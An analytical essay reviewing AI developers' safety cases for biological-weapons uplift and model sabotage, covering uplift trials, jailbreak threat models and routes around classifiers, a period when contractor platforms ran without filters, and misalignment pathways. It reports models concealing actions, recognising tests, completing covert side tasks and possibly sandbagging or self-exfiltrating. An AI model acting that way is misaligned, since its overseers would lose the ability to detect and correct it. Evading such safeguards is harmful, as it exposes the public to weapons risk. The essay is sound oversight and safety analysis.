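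Most participants instead failed at assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the DNA task, Hong and colleagues found from the chat logs that the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. So bad information was at least part of the obstacle, and a better model could correct it. Other evidence from the trial suggests that participants also lacked hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text describes poorly.

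The trial also shows why high test scores do not translate directly into help for beginners. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But experts write those questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Results with human users also depend heavily on the type of task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* also lists a 2026 study in which 57 novices became 4.16 times as accurate with AI, but on tasks done entirely on a computer.

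Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments can create a false sense of security when they assume attackers lack tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill. Part of their evidence is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined attacker can sometimes overcome this barrier, but not how many others tried and failed. Making explosives is also different work from making a virus.

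Automation may also make manual skill less important. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully carried out a standard DNA procedure. An attacker with a suitable robot would need less manual skill for that step. A safety case that relies on attackers lacking hands-on skill should therefore also give evidence about who can access such equipment.

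The 153-person trial is much weaker evidence about current models. Most of the models it tested date from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 became available to participants two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because newer biology tools make fewer sequence errors and people will get better at using AI. Both changes would increase uplift, but nobody has published a trial large enough to show by how much. A developer who cites the trial to argue that its newest model cannot help novices in a laboratory is assuming that more than a year of progress made no difference.

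The trial was also easier than a real attempt because participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised separate tasks without combining them into one project. The completion rates therefore do not estimate how many novices could make a virus on their own, even with 2025 models.

### Experts and novel weapons

Some critics think the focus on novices is misplaced. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more for the worst outcomes and will come sooner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends measuring uplift separately for each kind of actor. States and similarly resourced groups may gain relatively less because they start from a higher level, but a modest gain could matter more when they already have specialists and laboratories.

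A threshold expressed as a ratio does not show how many percentage points a model adds to an actor's chance of success. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent and an expert team's from 20 to 30 per cent (invented figures). The novice's uplift is five times and the team's is 1.5 times, so only the team's is within a limit of 2.8. But the model has added 0.4 percentage points to the novice's chance and 10 points to the team's. Which increase is worse depends on how many novices and teams would try, and uplift trials do not measure that.

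Coding agents may give experts more help. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how experts can use them to test and refine far more designs than before, and how less skilled people can use them to access specialised design tools.

Anthropic uses its threshold for novel weapons to assess how much a model could help skilled teams, and it relies heavily on expert judgement to do so. In 2025, specialists who tested Opus 4 thought it was unlikely to help experts substantially with new threats. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessments, describes a later trial with Claude Mythos Preview. Expert graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and could credibly be carried out. The model tended to over-engineer its proposals and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones.

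That is useful evidence about whether the model can replace an expert, but the combined criterion could miss some help. If a strong team wrote an executable plan without AI and then used the model to improve it modestly, the plan would not count as highly uplifted.

Anthropic again concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls below the threshold. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that this is probably right but had several objections to the process. Much of the conclusion depended on possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had given feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for this threshold since late May 2026. It had also not disclosed any independent assessment of chemical and biological risk before release, although it had sent outsiders a similar version of the model to assess other risks.

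The reviewers also questioned one automated test, a biological sequence design task. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the small units of text that models process), which would have cost about $50 at Anthropic's prices for a related model. The reviewers estimated that the people had received 2 to 10 times more resources. Models often do better on hard tasks when given more resources, so Anthropic may have underestimated this model's ability. The reviewers suggested that Anthropic publish how the score changes as the model's resources increase, to show whether the limit mattered.

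*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make and use a real weapon. Evidence that a model has crossed the threshold is therefore hard to get, while a developer can usually point to some weakness that suggests it has not. Mythos 5.1's weaknesses in judgement and planning were relevant, but a developer could strengthen the argument by stating beforehand which weaknesses must be present for the model to stay below the threshold, and what result would show that they were gone.

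### Comparing the assumed attacker with observed users

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps an assumed attacker, so they cannot show who would actually seek help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five real cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had published such evidence before. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm.

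The first case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military research institute on how a virus spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Claude is not available. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models.

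In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to older, weaker models, and Anthropic judged that those models gave mainly clerical help. In the third case, someone used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. The last two cases involved toxin research in state-supported programmes, mostly with stated medical aims.

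| | Attacker assumed for known weapons | Researchers in the five cases |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Basic technical background | Working scientists, some of them virologists |
| Resources | Modest | Institutions, and often state funding |
| What they lack | Specialist knowledge and troubleshooting help | Permitted access to Claude |
| Help from the model | Guidance through a long, unfamiliar process | Drafting, data analysis, study design and computational design |
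| Intent | To cause mass harm | Not established |

These cases do not refute the novice assumption. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and novel, and it found additional examples by searching activity linked to adversarial state institutions, a method suited to finding scientists rather than lone novices. A novice who asked openly for help with a known weapon would probably be refused or blocked, and might never appear in such a report. Anthropic's view of misuse was also incomplete because its classifiers did not cover human-feedback contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

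The cases also fall well short of proving that states used Claude to develop weapons. Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed the findings before publication, described them as examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic is more cautious, emphasising that the same research could produce vaccines, treatments or weapons. It searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

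The cases do show that safeguards designed around one attacker can leave another largely unaffected. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through, which the company says was by design. Anthropic had built it to keep novices from getting information about known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, but these researchers were working on new compounds. Blocking every such request would also stop a lot of legitimate medical work.

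Anthropic has changed its position on skilled users accordingly. It says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give this assurance for current models. It has restricted recent models such as Claude Fable 5 more tightly, and now argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. These programmes depend on a different assumption, that a developer can tell which scientists and institutions to trust. The first case suggests that this is hard, because the grant application presented the work as civilian research.

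A safety case for these models would need evidence about skilled users, which trials with novices cannot supply. The novel-weapons threshold is closer to covering such users, but it concerns an actor who lacks the knowledge of a world-leading specialist. The researchers in Anthropic's cases mostly wanted to do familiar work faster. A developer could measure how much a model helps with this by giving working scientists a harmless project of similar difficulty and comparing their speed and the quality of their results with and without the model.

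## Testing assumptions about how safeguards would be defeated

When a developer can no longer show that a model would give an attacker little help, its safety case has to rely on safeguards, and so on assumptions about how someone would get past them. Anthropic makes this kind of argument about known chemical and biological weapons in section 4.6 of its February 2026 risk report. It could not rule out that its stronger models would significantly help people with basic technical training, but it still rated the risk very low because it thought such people would struggle to get enough help past the safeguards. The argument matters more now because Anthropic treats the newer Claude Mythos 5 as having this dangerous capability.

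The main safeguard is a set of classifiers that check users' questions and the model's answers in real time. Anthropic also pays outside hackers to report weaknesses, hires firms to search criminal forums, and vets customers who need unfiltered access.

Anthropic's policy required the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. In May 2025, Anthropic interpreted this as requiring it to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in their way. It rejected a stricter reading that would have required it to guard against every route. Under the interpretation it chose, a mistake about which routes are likely can leave a dangerous one with little protection.

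### Why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks

The argument has five steps:

1. Making a biological weapon is complex and takes months.
2. A non-expert would therefore need persistent guidance, with dozens of questions over weeks or months.
3. The safeguards would normally block those questions, so the attacker would need a jailbreak, which is a technique for getting a model to answer what it should refuse.
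4. To be useful for that long, the jailbreak would have to work on most questions in the field and leave the quality of the answers largely intact.
5. Anthropic should therefore give priority to preventing, finding and repairing jailbreaks with both properties, which it calls "highly effective universal jailbreaks".

The alternative is a narrow jailbreak, which works for only one or a few prompts (CNAS, a US think tank, 2026). To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a narrow technique succeeds on 20 per cent of questions, a universal one succeeds on 95 per cent, and the attacker gets one try at each question. An attacker who needs 30 answers has a 21 per cent chance of getting them all with the universal technique and practically no chance with the narrow one. But an attacker who needs only one answer has a 20 per cent chance of getting it with the narrow technique.

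The same choice affects how to read Anthropic's test results. Before May 2025, the company ran a public challenge in which people tried to get a model protected by an early version of the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. The number of people who succeeded is therefore four if an attacker needs sustained help, but 339 if one answer is enough.

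Those four people each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. Even after getting seven answers, they needed at least three more hours to get the last one. This is good evidence that sustained access was hard to get in that test. However, the classifiers Anthropic then deployed were smaller and blocked fewer harmless requests, and the company acknowledged that they might be less robust.

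Step 2 has the weakest published support. Anthropic attributes it to consultations with experts and keeps the detailed threat models internal. It also acknowledges that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out without further help. Anthropic wrote that it was "not in a position to have a confident view" on how likely that is. It expected that people with months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from sustained help than from a single interaction. That comparison is probably right, but it doesn't show that one session provides little help, which must be true for the safety case to set single sessions aside.

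In 2025, Anthropic "provisionally excluded" short interactions from its main analysis. Nine months later, Section 4.6 repeats the assumption in nearly the same words without new evidence.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on how long an attacker would need a model's help. Participants in Anthropic's planning trial had only two days, so its results suggest that a model can help a lot with a plan in a short time. But every participant's plan had critical failures, and an attacker would probably need more help later to find and fix them. The misuse cases Anthropic described in September include both long and short use, but the users were working scientists, so the cases are weak evidence about novices.

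In its August report, Anthropic doubted that a single interaction would achieve much, citing the models' poor strategic judgement as one reason. The blogger thezvi (2026) replies in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one interaction could help substantially, because an attacker may have a workable strategy and be stuck on only one or a few problems, such as a specific piece of knowledge they lack. This seems most plausible for someone with relevant training. A complete beginner would have more problems, and might not recognise them until the work went wrong.

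Researchers could test the assumption directly in a trial that gives novices a harmless two-month laboratory project. One group would have the model throughout, one would have it only on the first day, and one would not have it at all. If the first-day group achieved most of the gain that the full-access group showed over the group without the model, Anthropic would have to give narrow jailbreaks much more weight.

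### What protection remains if the assumption is wrong

Anthropic offers a fallback argument in case short interactions give significant help. The classifiers are meant to block brief requests as well as long projects, and many jailbreaks appear to make the model's answers worse. The company says it is less confident in this case.

Some evidence supports the first point. Anthropic reports that, in testing before release, the classifiers blocked 98.3 per cent of a set of attacks that had extracted substantial detail from an earlier version. But someone who needs only one answer can keep trying, and the test used attacks Anthropic already knew about.

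The evidence that jailbreaks make answers worse is less convincing. In the public challenge, answers from successful jailbreaks averaged about 4.8 points across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for a model with no safeguards. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher. Participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, and Anthropic thinks this explains much of the difference. A real attacker who needed only a few answers would have reason to keep improving them. In February, Anthropic still described its testing of this effect as limited.

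If attackers need months of help, they leave a long record that gives a developer many chances to notice them. In October 2024, Anthropic listed slower, more thorough classifiers that review conversations afterwards as one of four planned layers of protection. In May 2025, it expected to use them to identify jailbreaks. By February 2026, it had "de-emphasized" this monitoring because it had not found the results useful enough to act on.

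The company has since become more interested in looking across conversations. It is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report on ai.rud.is. One reason is that each request in a weapons project may look harmless on its own. Thirty days of data would help against an attacker who works for weeks, but would cover only part of a project that takes months.

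### Other ways to get sustained help

Section 4.6 lists eight ways an attacker might get persistent guidance, one of which is withheld for public safety. Anthropic considers a publicly known jailbreak the most likely.

| Route | Why Anthropic thought it rare or unlikely |
|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search | Testing finds few of them, and Anthropic expects to notice and repair any that become public |
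| A universal jailbreak that the attacker discovers | Even extensive testing finds few, most seem to weaken the model, and repairs for known ones may stop unknown ones too |
| A secret universal jailbreak from someone else, such as a black-market seller | Several unlikely events would have to happen together |
| A trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers | Anthropic vets these customers, monitors their use and looks for leaked credentials |
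| Theft of the model's weights by the attacker | Security makes theft very difficult for most attackers |
| An unprotected copy that another thief has made widely available | The thief would have to steal the weights and distribute the copy before Anthropic could get it shut down |
| Questions that seem harmless but add up to useful help | Anthropic designed the classifiers to limit this tactic |
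| Withheld | Withheld |

Anthropic became less confident in some of these judgements between 2025 and 2026. In May 2025, it considered an attacker unlikely to discover a jailbreak alone, because they would have to find it well before everyone else who was looking. By February 2026, it called this "plausible", although it still thought the obstacles were large. Its verdict on exemptions changed from "unlikely" to "unlikely, though not implausible".

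For an attacker to buy a jailbreak on the black market, the seller would have to hide it from Anthropic and sell it only to people who kept it secret, and the attacker would have to be among them and accept the risk of being caught. Multiplying the chances of these events gives a very small number only if they are independent, and they may not be, because a seller who wants to keep a jailbreak working already has a reason to choose discreet buyers. Anthropic tries to make selling less attractive by paying for reports of jailbreaks, and raised its top reward from $26,000 in 2025 to $45,000. It also treats any sign that jailbreaks sell for more than its top reward as a warning that the programme may be failing.

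One life sciences company could already use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them too. Anthropic also offers models without these classifiers on classified US government networks, where access depends on security clearances. In November 2025, it began limiting large organisations' exemptions to individual employees who needed them, which reduces the number of people with access. But it expects to grant more exemptions over time, so this route could become more likely even if the vetting stays equally good.

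Anthropic does not give probabilities for the routes or estimate their combined risk. The risks from several unlikely routes can add up. If each of the seven less likely routes independently had a 3 per cent chance of being open to a determined attacker in a given year, there would be a 19 per cent chance that at least one was open. A reviewer should therefore ask for an estimate of the total risk as well as a reason for dismissing each route.

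The August report also considers whether someone could use hidden instructions to hijack an AI agent that has an exemption. Anthropic rates significant help with a biological weapon by this route as extremely unlikely, according to ai.rud.is. Part of its argument is that if hijacking agents worked well, criminals would already be doing it to get free use of AI models for ordinary work, and nobody has reported a significant operation of this kind. This is some evidence that hijacking is difficult. However, a criminal seeking free computing needs a method that works cheaply and often, whereas an attacker who wants weapons help might need to hijack only one agent.

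### Checking the jailbreak forecast

In May 2025, Anthropic turned one of its assumptions into a forecast that others could check. It predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available on at most 1 day in 5 to 10. It added that if such jailbreaks were far more common, it would very likely notice and could consider more burdensome fixes.

The forecast depends on both how often public jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts:

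share of days = new public jailbreaks per year × days each one works ÷ 365

The limit allows about four to seven non-overlapping public jailbreaks a year if every repair takes 10 days, but only about one if repairs take 60 days.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it knew of no public universal jailbreak since it launched the classifiers nine months earlier. Under the forecast, one could have been available for roughly 27 to 55 days of that period. As far as anyone has reported, the forecast was right, and even cautious.

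The result on repairs was worse. Anthropic had expected to fix many problems within 1 to 10 days and others over weeks or months. In one experiment, it had trained a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluated it in another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. But the jailbreaks that hackers and outside testers reported privately took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped, and it was still working on the most recent one. It did not publish the repair times.

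Anthropic had based the forecast partly on its ability to fix jailbreaks quickly. The forecast held because no public jailbreak appeared, so its success provides little evidence of that ability. Slow repairs also make it more likely that an attacker will independently discover a weakness that Anthropic knows about but has not yet fixed.

Anthropic defines a jailbreak as "publicly known" if it is easy to find with an internet search, so finding none is fairly good evidence that no public jailbreak existed. It is much weaker evidence that no secret jailbreak existed. The firms Anthropic hires to search private forums found none, but the company accepts that they may not have gained access to the right forums. Anthropic also had less chance of seeing a secret jailbreak in use because it had scaled back its monitoring of past conversations.

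The number of jailbreaks a developer finds also depends on who looks and how much access they have. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that direct access to classifier scores helped the government testers refine their attacks, and that longer collaboration let them find more complex weaknesses than single evaluations would. From the August report, thezvi concludes that UK AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, and doubts that even its testers are close to the limit of what is possible. If so, a period in which the programme for outside hackers turns up few jailbreaks is weak evidence about what a more capable attacker could find.

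Results from other tests are mixed. CNAS reports that by January 2026 Anthropic's defenses had achieved zero universal jailbreaks for the first time. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes research that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Although this doesn't show that anyone got past Anthropic's biology classifiers, it makes it risky to assume that universal jailbreaks have become rare across the industry.

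### Contractors with no filters

While Anthropic was looking for people who could get past its classifiers, about 50,000 contractors were using its models with the biology classifiers off. They worked for outside vendors on human feedback platforms, talking to models and rating their answers to produce training data. The classifiers did not block anything on these platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with the stronger safeguards, until April 2026. Contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time, according to The Next Web.

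The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which stopped the classifiers from blocking content and the system from recording what they would have flagged, so no warnings reached a reviewer. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors were responsible for vetting the contractors, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers covered in section 4.6. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

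None of the routes in section 4.6 covered this. The closest was misuse of a trusted customer's exemption, which Anthropic considered unlikely because it vets those customers itself. But Anthropic had not vetted the contractors, who outnumbered the exemptions available to the life sciences company by about five to one. The withheld route did not cover the contractors either, since Anthropic later wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

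The jailbreak forecast didn't cover the problem either, because it counted only public jailbreaks. But Anthropic had written in both 2025 and February 2026 that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions, it would treat this as somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available for that period, only worse. Although it expected such periods to be rare, the classifiers were off for these 50,000 people for eleven months.

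Anthropic later searched for signs of misuse by having Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had typed in the retained transcripts for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered subjects with both harmless and harmful uses.

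This is reasonable evidence that contractors did not misuse the models openly or on a large scale. The red-teaming transcripts are the largest source of uncertainty. Anthropic said that a red-teaming job would have given an attacker suitable access, and the attacker's dangerous questions would have looked like part of the job. If Anthropic drew its random sample from the 378 flagged transcripts, and ten of those contained real misuse, the sample had about a 43 per cent chance of missing all ten.

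Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This judgment again relies on the assumption that attackers need sustained help, and it treats conversation length as a measure of how much help a person got. But each contractor had about 2,660 exchanges on average, far more than the "dozens of queries" in section 4.6, so someone could have spread a long project over many short conversations. To rule that out, reviewers would need to group the transcripts by person and read them in order. Anthropic itself now wants longer data retention to catch this kind of pattern.

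In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a second incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, their access included Claude Mythos Preview without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. In February, the company had listed stolen credentials as a risk, but mainly in connection with customers with exemptions.

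In August, Anthropic raised its February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low but not negligible" to "low". It had found no evidence of harm, but wrote that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which is a good reason to change the rating. The argument failed because it relied on the classifiers running wherever people could use the models, and nobody had checked that on the contractor platforms. It also relied on an assumption about how long an attacker needs help, which the gap does not show to be wrong.

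Anthropic already had a procedure that could have found the problem. In May 2025, it committed to keeping an inventory of where its models were used and whether the safeguards worked there. By February, it was regularly sending identical test questions through its own service and those of Amazon and Google to check that all three blocked the same content. Sending one of those questions through the contractor platforms in May 2025 would have revealed the gap.

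## Testing assumptions about how a misaligned model would behave

Classifiers stop people from getting dangerous answers out of a model, but they give little protection against harm a model does on its own initiative. Developers now give their models many opportunities to do such harm. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview heavily to write code and generate data. A model that worked against them could damage the research and software meant to keep later models safe.

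Under Anthropic's August 2026 definition, which thezvi quotes, a computation inside a model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and if a reasonable person who fully understood the computation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (Anthropic's published principles for Claude). The definition excludes honest mistakes but includes reasoning that nobody can observe, so Anthropic cannot measure misalignment directly and has to infer it from what models write and do.

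Anthropic's safety case covers eight pathways. In each, the model does something that makes a later catastrophe more likely:

1. It holds back effort across much of the company's safety research.
2. It undermines particular safety projects, for example by altering results.
3. It hides backdoors in code that a future misaligned model could use.
4. It poisons the training data of future models.
5. It copies its own weights to outside computers and operates there by itself.
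6. It keeps running inside the company's systems without permission or oversight.
7. It undermines research at other well-resourced AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

Anthropic argues separately that these eight are enough.

### How the argument changed between October 2025 and August 2026

Anthropic (2025) first made the argument in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which made three main claims. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when testers told it to. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. The first two claims are what Clymer and colleagues call inability arguments, so the pilot depended heavily on Opus 4 being too weak to carry out a complicated plan in secret.

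This reassured Anthropic more about pathways that require long, reliable and hidden work than about harm from a single action. The independent evaluator METR objected in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic had not explained how complicated an attempt to undermine a safety project or poison training data would have to be. If a small change in the right place were enough, a model could be bad at long tasks and still be dangerous.

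The pilot also included a ninth pathway, in which the model leaks secrets to damage its developer. Anthropic was least able to rule out this pathway, but considered it the furthest from direct catastrophe. Later reports do not list it.

Anthropic expected its methods to become outdated. It wrote that relatively near-future models might be able to deliberately subvert many of its alignment tests, which look for dangerous goals and other misaligned behaviour. By the time it published, two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had already shown signs of recognising when they were being tested.

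In February 2026, Anthropic explained that it would now write sabotage risk reports for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and the assessments were more subjective than it wanted. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 no longer presented the model's unreliability as a separate claim, but as one reason to believe that the model could not undermine the alignment tests. The argument now relied more on those tests having found no dangerous goals.

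In April, Anthropic updated the argument for Mythos Preview. The company did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals or could deceive people well enough to invalidate the evidence. But the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had actively concealed what they were doing. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* noted that Anthropic called Mythos its best-aligned model but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released. Both can be true, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

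| Date | Models | Main support for the argument | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | The model fails at long tasks and cannot hide complex plans | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Tests found no dangerous goals, and the model could not undermine the tests | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | No sign of dangerous goals, and deception too weak to invalidate the evidence | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
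| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Low |

### How the August report adds up the risk

The August report makes the structure of the argument more explicit. It starts with a sum:

total risk = listed pathways + unlisted pathways + deliberately engineered misalignment

The terms for listed and unlisted pathways cover misalignment that emerges unintentionally. The last term covers misalignment that a person or another AI deliberately plants in the model, for instance through its training data. Anthropic rates this risk low, arguing that a capable backdoor would be hard to insert without detection and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. thezvi answers that someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and accidentally cause something much worse.

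Anthropic then divides the risk from the listed pathways between three kinds of misalignment:

- Known misalignment is behaviour that Anthropic has reason to think exists.
- Unknown severe pervasive misalignment would occur across a broad range of inputs, so Anthropic would expect it to show up in training or testing.
- Unknown severe context-dependent misalignment would occur only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

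For each kind, it uses the same formula:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm not mitigated

The ratings are in words, and most of them rest on one of the report's numbered claims.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
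| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low in combination with harm (Claim 4) | See probability | Low (Claim 5) |

The formulas are true by definition, as thezvi points out, so they cannot lower the risk. They are useful because they show which judgements the conclusion depends on. For most harm inside Anthropic, for example, Claim 5 relies on four steps: a model attempting harm would probably try several times, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, staff would notice at least one, and they would then fix the problem. thezvi doubts that staff would notice an attempt, because Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misaligned behaviour, and a dangerous attempt might not look very different.

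The distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment also has a weakness. thezvi observes that the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model would behave well in every test it recognised but badly in much of its real work. Anthropic would have to classify the misalignment as context-dependent, a label that sounds limited, even though the misalignment could affect almost everything the model did after release.

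### What follows if models can hide misbehaviour

Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It is not a factor in the formula, but it supports several of the factors. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

Anthropic thinks the harm from known misalignment is low, partly because it has found no hidden motive behind the behaviour. It considers pervasive misalignment very unlikely because earlier models with similar training showed none, and tests of the new models found none either. It makes the same kind of argument about context-dependent misalignment, but with less confidence. Each of these arguments treats a lack of evidence as a sign of safety, which is reasonable only if misaligned models would leave evidence. Mitigation also depends on models leaving evidence, since staff cannot respond to an attempt they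 do not notice.

The following numbers are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary. Each cell multiplies probability, harm and the share not mitigated.

| Kind of misalignment | Claim 1 is true | Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.001 × 1,000 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 18 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.01 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 100 × 0.5 = 5 |
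| Total | 0.5 | 24 |

If Claim 1 is false, the total is 48 times higher because several factors rise together and the formula multiplies them. No single factor rises more than 20-fold.

A small doubt about Claim 1 therefore greatly increases the expected risk. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the claim is false, the expected risk is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 24, or about 1.7. That is more than three times the figure for a developer who assumes the claim is true, and over 70 per cent of it comes from the case where the claim is false.

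Treating the claims as independent safeguards is a mistake because it understates the risk. Suppose a reviewer takes the same numbers, allows for the 5 per cent doubt, and averages each factor for pervasive misalignment separately. The average probability is about 0.002 and the average share not mitigated is 0.33, which gives a risk of about 0.64. The correct figure is almost twice as high, at about 1.19, because mitigation is most likely to fail in the cases where the misalignment is most likely.

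People can also make this mistake in words. Hidden misalignment could make both "very unlikely to exist" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" wrong, even though they sound like two separate protections. thezvi rejects Claim 6 because any pervasive misalignment that exists has already escaped detection, so Anthropic has probably not mitigated it. A reviewer should therefore assume Claim 1 is false and re-estimate every other factor.

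### The evidence that models cannot hide well

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. Anthropic supports Claim 1 by arguing that models are bad at complex reasoning without these visible steps. They also struggle to keep incriminating thoughts out of what they write, to disguise their actions, and to misbehave only on selected occasions.

The pilot report describes how Anthropic tested some of these skills. In SHADE-Arena, testers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and the model has to complete the side task without getting caught. When Opus 4 used visible reasoning, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. In another test, testers told Opus 4 to do machine-learning research badly without a weaker model noticing. It usually made obvious attempts at sabotage often enough for the weaker model to catch it, and otherwise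 it did the research adequately.

A third test measured whether Opus 4 could choose when to misbehave. Opus 4 did extremely badly under the conditions most like Anthropic's occasional checks on real use, but it was somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored cases looked obviously different. The result therefore depends partly on how easily a model can tell the two apart.

The testers told the model to hide, so a failure suggests that the model lacked the ability, whatever its own inclinations. But the results are only a lower bound on what the model could do, because Anthropic was not highly confident that it had elicited the model's full ability and thought that better prompts might noticeably improve performance.

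The evidence has become less reassuring as models have improved. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and called this concerning. METR expected that extra training could raise the scores further (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in the other results.

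For Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the covert capabilities it had observed did not reduce its confidence in the risk assessment. It later described Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models it had tested at controlling its visible reasoning and completing covert side tasks, though monitoring found no sandbagging or long-term strategic deception. The meaning of "strong" in Claim 1 therefore matters more with each model. As with the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic could state in advance what test score would make it abandon the claim.

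Anthropic also relies on continuity with earlier models. In the pilot, it argued that Opus 4 fitted a gradual trend of improving but limited reliability. If Opus 4 had been faking its errors, models would have had to go quickly from being unreliable to being both reliable and inclined to hide it. This argument is good when two models are similar, but METR thought the changes in scale and training for Opus 4.6 might be large enough that the behaviour of Opus 4.5 gave no strong assurance.

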